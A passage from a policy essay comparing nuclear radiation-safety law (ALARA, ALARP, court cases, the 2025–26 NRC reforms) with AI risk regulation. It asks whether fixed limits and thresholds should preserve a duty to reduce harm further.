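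The court found no breach, by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the leading judgment, held that "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depended on the general knowledge and standards of the time. In his view, employers could rely on the code until official proposals for a lower limit appeared in the late 1980s. Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented, as they thought the code itself and other published material should have alerted employers by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing.

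The number that decided *Baker* was only a recommendation, so a limit in a statute would presumably carry more weight. But Lord Mance accepted that an employer can be negligent by failing to seek out facts that aren't obvious. A company that trains the most capable AI models often knows more about their dangers than the officials who write codes of practice, so it would have more trouble arguing that it had relied on general knowledge. Learned Hand's decision about tugboat radios also supports a duty to go further, since he found the owner at fault even though it had done as much as most of the industry.

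American courts have mostly refused to let injured people sue over ALARA. Van Heuverswyn cites a review by Donald Jose, who found that most judges followed the O'Connor doctrine. Under this doctrine, ALARA is a good professional philosophy but too unclear to serve as the minimum standard of care that a jury applies, because each jury would then set its own nuclear safety standard. Some judges have departed from the doctrine, which leaves operators unsure of their legal position.

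The O'Connor doctrine rules out enforcing the duty to go further through lawsuits, but nuclear inspectors can still ask why doses aren't lower. AI has far fewer inspectors, so if courts treated a developer's compliance with a limit as conclusive, there might be nobody to ask what else it could have done.

European judges have disagreed about whether a fixed legal limit leaves a duty to go further. In February 1999, a judge in Antwerp ordered a waste incinerator to close for breaching the precautionary principle. The Court of Appeal reversed the order, partly because the authorities had already applied that principle when they set the emission limits in the incinerator's licence. On this reasoning, complying with the limit also satisfies the wider duty.

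The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view in an earlier case, C-376/90. Belgium had set stricter radiation limits for apprentices aged 16 to 18 than an EU directive did. The European Commission objected that a country wanting more protection should keep the common limits and make firms do more to reduce exposure below them. The court sided with Belgium. It described the ICRP's dose limits as guidance and said the principle behind them was to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

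### The American and British nuclear reforms

The United States may soon deliberately end the duty to go below the limit, rather than let it lapse through neglect. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") and to consider fixed radiation limits instead. The order, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics, states that the present approach "lack[s] sound scientific basis" and produces "irrational results". *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy had already cut mentions of ALARA by March 2026.

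The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed its own changes in July. Its announcement, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), said that the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same and that ALARA would be removed. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) explains that a "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with firms taking stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The commission's page tracking its new rules gives the order's deadline for final versions as 18 months, which runs out in late November 2026.

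The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, objects that the present standards are too subjective, because firms can't tell how much protection is enough and inspectors may enforce the rules selectively or inconsistently. This is a fair criticism of any duty that depends on the word "reasonable". But the commission already had a less subjective version in Appendix I, which uses a published price to determine how much protection is enough.

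The commission estimates in its draft analysis that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators nearly $1 million. At $1,000 per man-rem, the change would stop being worthwhile if it raised total doses by more than about 10,500 man-rem a year. A higher dollar value per man-rem would lower that threshold.

The proposal also loosens the limits that would now provide most of the protection. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year total, and the commission could vary the limits for the public case by case.

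Whether going below the limit prevents any harm depends on a disputed question in biology. Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size, so a worker who receives 4,900 millirem a year is within the limit but in much more danger than one who receives 100. The Idaho researchers reply that studies find no statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirem when people receive the dose slowly. If there is a threshold at that level, reducing a dose from 4,900 to 100 prevents no harm. But the lack of a significant result is weak evidence for a threshold, because detecting a small extra risk of cancer takes a very large study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* adds that the commission itself confirmed the basic science behind the no-threshold model.

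The argument for a threshold has no counterpart in AI. If a limit allows a model to cause $150 million of harm a year, any harm below that limit still hurts somebody, and preventing part of it is worth something.

The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* says firms could choose to keep their present radiation programmes. The next few years may therefore show how much the duty mattered. If doses climb towards the limit without the duty, ALARA was holding them down, but if they stay low, habit and better equipment were probably responsible.

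#### The British proposal

A review of nuclear regulation for the British government reached a milder conclusion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review criticised ALARP for sometimes working as a "ratchet" that requires ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. For instance, regulators lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. When regulators turn each improvement into the next target, a firm that improves makes its own future duties stricter.

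The duty to go further currently applies even to risks at or below the broadly acceptable level. The review recommended that regulators treat these risks as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary", which would make that level a presumed stopping point.

This might do little harm around a nuclear site, where the number of people at risk is limited, but it could remove the duty almost entirely for AI. In the version of the five-measure example where 100 million people share the risk of death, each person's risk is below HSE's boundary of 1 in a million before the developer adds any safety measures. Regulators would presume that the developer had done enough even if it skipped refusal training, which costs $2 million and halves the number of deaths.

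### Limits and triggers in AI law

Most of the numbers in AI rules, including the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, trigger legal duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold above which developers had to report to the government, but his successor rescinded the order in January 2025. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger.

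The stopping rule is still needed above a compute threshold, because a developer who crosses the threshold has not yet shown that anything is safe. But the threshold can encourage developers to stay just below it to avoid the extra duties.

The $1 billion figure in California's SB 53 helps define which harms are catastrophic, and so which risks a developer's framework must address. It sets no maximum probability for such a harm, and is neither a trigger of this kind nor a limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the figure as an amount of harm per year to compare safeguards, but the law does not use it that way. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also sets no maximum probability.

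Company capability thresholds are triggers too, because they start a requirement for safeguards. In practice, a company may also stop adding safeguards once it meets that requirement. Suppose a policy requires refusal training and classifiers for any model that reaches a certain capability, and allows release once both are in place. The developer in the example could follow this policy and still leave $40 million of harm. The policy would not make it consider identity checks, which a factor of 3 would require. If a law makes developers follow their published policies, inspectors will compare the safeguards with the policy and may never ask about measures it doesn't mention.

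### Should the law limit risk itself?

Koessler and colleagues examine the alternative of limiting the probability and severity of harm directly. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues' main argument is that a risk limit concerns the harm itself, whereas a compute or capability threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Expressing different risks in the same units would also help regulators notice if a company was spending heavily to prevent a few deaths from one danger while ignoring many from another. They concede that good risk estimates would make this possible even without a limit.

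A company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also has to act on its risk estimate. Regulators don't need to choose the safeguards, so companies have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

However, nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists and weak points in society. General-purpose models also have many effects that their developers can neither foresee nor prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict a limit to certain harms, such as single large events for which no other company downstream could be held responsible.

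People will also disagree about how much risk to accept, which involves the value of a life and the interests of future generations. But AI companies already decide this whenever they release a model, usually without saying so. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide it instead.

#### The temptation to lower the estimate

Fixed limits and stopping rules both give companies a reason to produce low estimates, but they differ in how far a company has to distort its figures.

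Suppose the limit in the example is $95 million. After refusal training, the developer's honest estimate of the remaining harm is $100 million, so it must add classifiers, which cost $15 million a year. It could avoid them by lowering its estimate by 6%, which no inspector would notice. Under a stopping rule with a factor of 3, it could avoid them only by claiming that they prevent less than $5 million of harm, when they actually prevent $60 million. Small errors therefore matter most when the estimated harm is close to the limit or, under a stopping rule, when a measure is close to the stopping point.

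Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several outside assessors. For biological weapons, one assessor might judge how much a model helps with ideas, another how much it helps with acquiring materials, and so on through to release. An assessor who sees only one stage has less opportunity to steer the final estimate.

They conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. A company would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which its risk limit would help it choose. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The company would then be less likely to let a doubtful estimate override other reasons for acting. But a reckless company could exceed the limit and carry on unless the regulator had the power to stop it.

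#### Intolerable risk and monthly ceilings

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies and governments on how to set them. It recommends a safety margin to allow for errors, a comparison with a suitable base case, and consultation with people outside the company. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, and for erring on the side of safety where data are scarce. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, it covers large-scale discrimination and misinformation, whose probability and severity are even harder to express in one number.

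A threshold for intolerable risk corresponds to HSE's upper boundary. A company that stays below it has shown only that its model belongs in one of the lower zones. In the middle zone, the company would still have the ALARP duty, which the Seoul promise doesn't mention. The phrase "adequately mitigated" could cover such a duty, but each company decides what is adequate.

The period and scope of a limit can change how strict it is. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. If the ceiling were a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a month, a developer that used its whole allowance every month for ten years would run a total risk of about 11%. A cheap measure that halved the monthly risk would reduce the total to about 6%, but the ceiling alone would not require it. Koessler and colleagues advise setting stricter limits for shorter periods. They also note that a short period can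 exclude slow harms, since someone who gets help from a model may need years to build a biological weapon.

Separate limits for separate dangers cause a similar problem, because the permitted risks add up. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. If lawmakers gave ten kinds of AI misuse their own limits without checking the sum, they could allow ten times as much harm as they intended.

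Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly set their own limits. A company that does this can put the limit just above the risk it already runs, in which case the limit does nothing except give the impression that someone has checked the risk.

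### Designs that keep the duty alive

The simplest way to protect the duty to go further is to write it into law separately from the limit and set the limit well above the level that most firms can reach. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation works with a legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year for radiation workers and an objective of 1 millisievert, and says firms should also reduce normal doses so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer whose workers receive 5 millisieverts a year is well within the legal limit but still has to explain why it hasn't reduced their doses to 4.

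Inspectors also need something definite to check below the limit. A published price for harm, like the $1,000 per man-rem in Appendix I, lets them test a refusal to go further with a calculation, provided that someone updates the price. They can also check written records. Guidance from the Department of Energy (2014), issued before the department retreated from ALARA, required contractors to meet dose limits "regardless of the cost" and to record how they had applied ALARA below them. The records proved compliance, and sharing them gave other contractors data on costs and designs. AI developers could share similar records of what their safeguards cost and how well they worked, after removing details that would help attackers. This would also help create the standards of good practice that AI inspectors lack.

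An early warning can make a firm look for improvements before it breaches a limit. Under Appendix I, a reactor's operator must investigate if one quarter's releases cause more than half the exposure the design objective allows for a year. It must then start correcting the cause and report to the commission within 30 days of the quarter's end. An AI developer could make a similar commitment about jailbreaks. If its safety case assumed twenty serious jailbreaks a year and testers or users found eleven in one quarter, it would have to investigate and reconsider the safeguards it had rejected.

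The law can set how much weight courts give to compliance. If holding a certificate or meeting a limit is a complete defence, a developer has no legal reason to go further once it qualifies. If compliance only creates a presumption of reasonable care, an injured person can still win by showing that the developer ignored a cheap and effective measure. The presumption would be better justified if the certifier had examined the measures the developer rejected as well as those it adopted.

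A lower cut-off, below which nobody has to justify stopping, would save effort on trivial risks. For AI, it should depend on the total expected harm rather than each person's share. With a cut-off of $1 million a year, the developer in the five-measure example could skip further analysis only after preventing nearly all of the harm.

Where nobody can estimate the total harm, as with biological weapons, nobody could check compliance with a limit on it. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum set of safeguards at each capability level and make the developer justify in writing why it won't add the next safeguard. Reaching a capability level would then only trigger these requirements, and meeting the minimum would not end the developer's duty.
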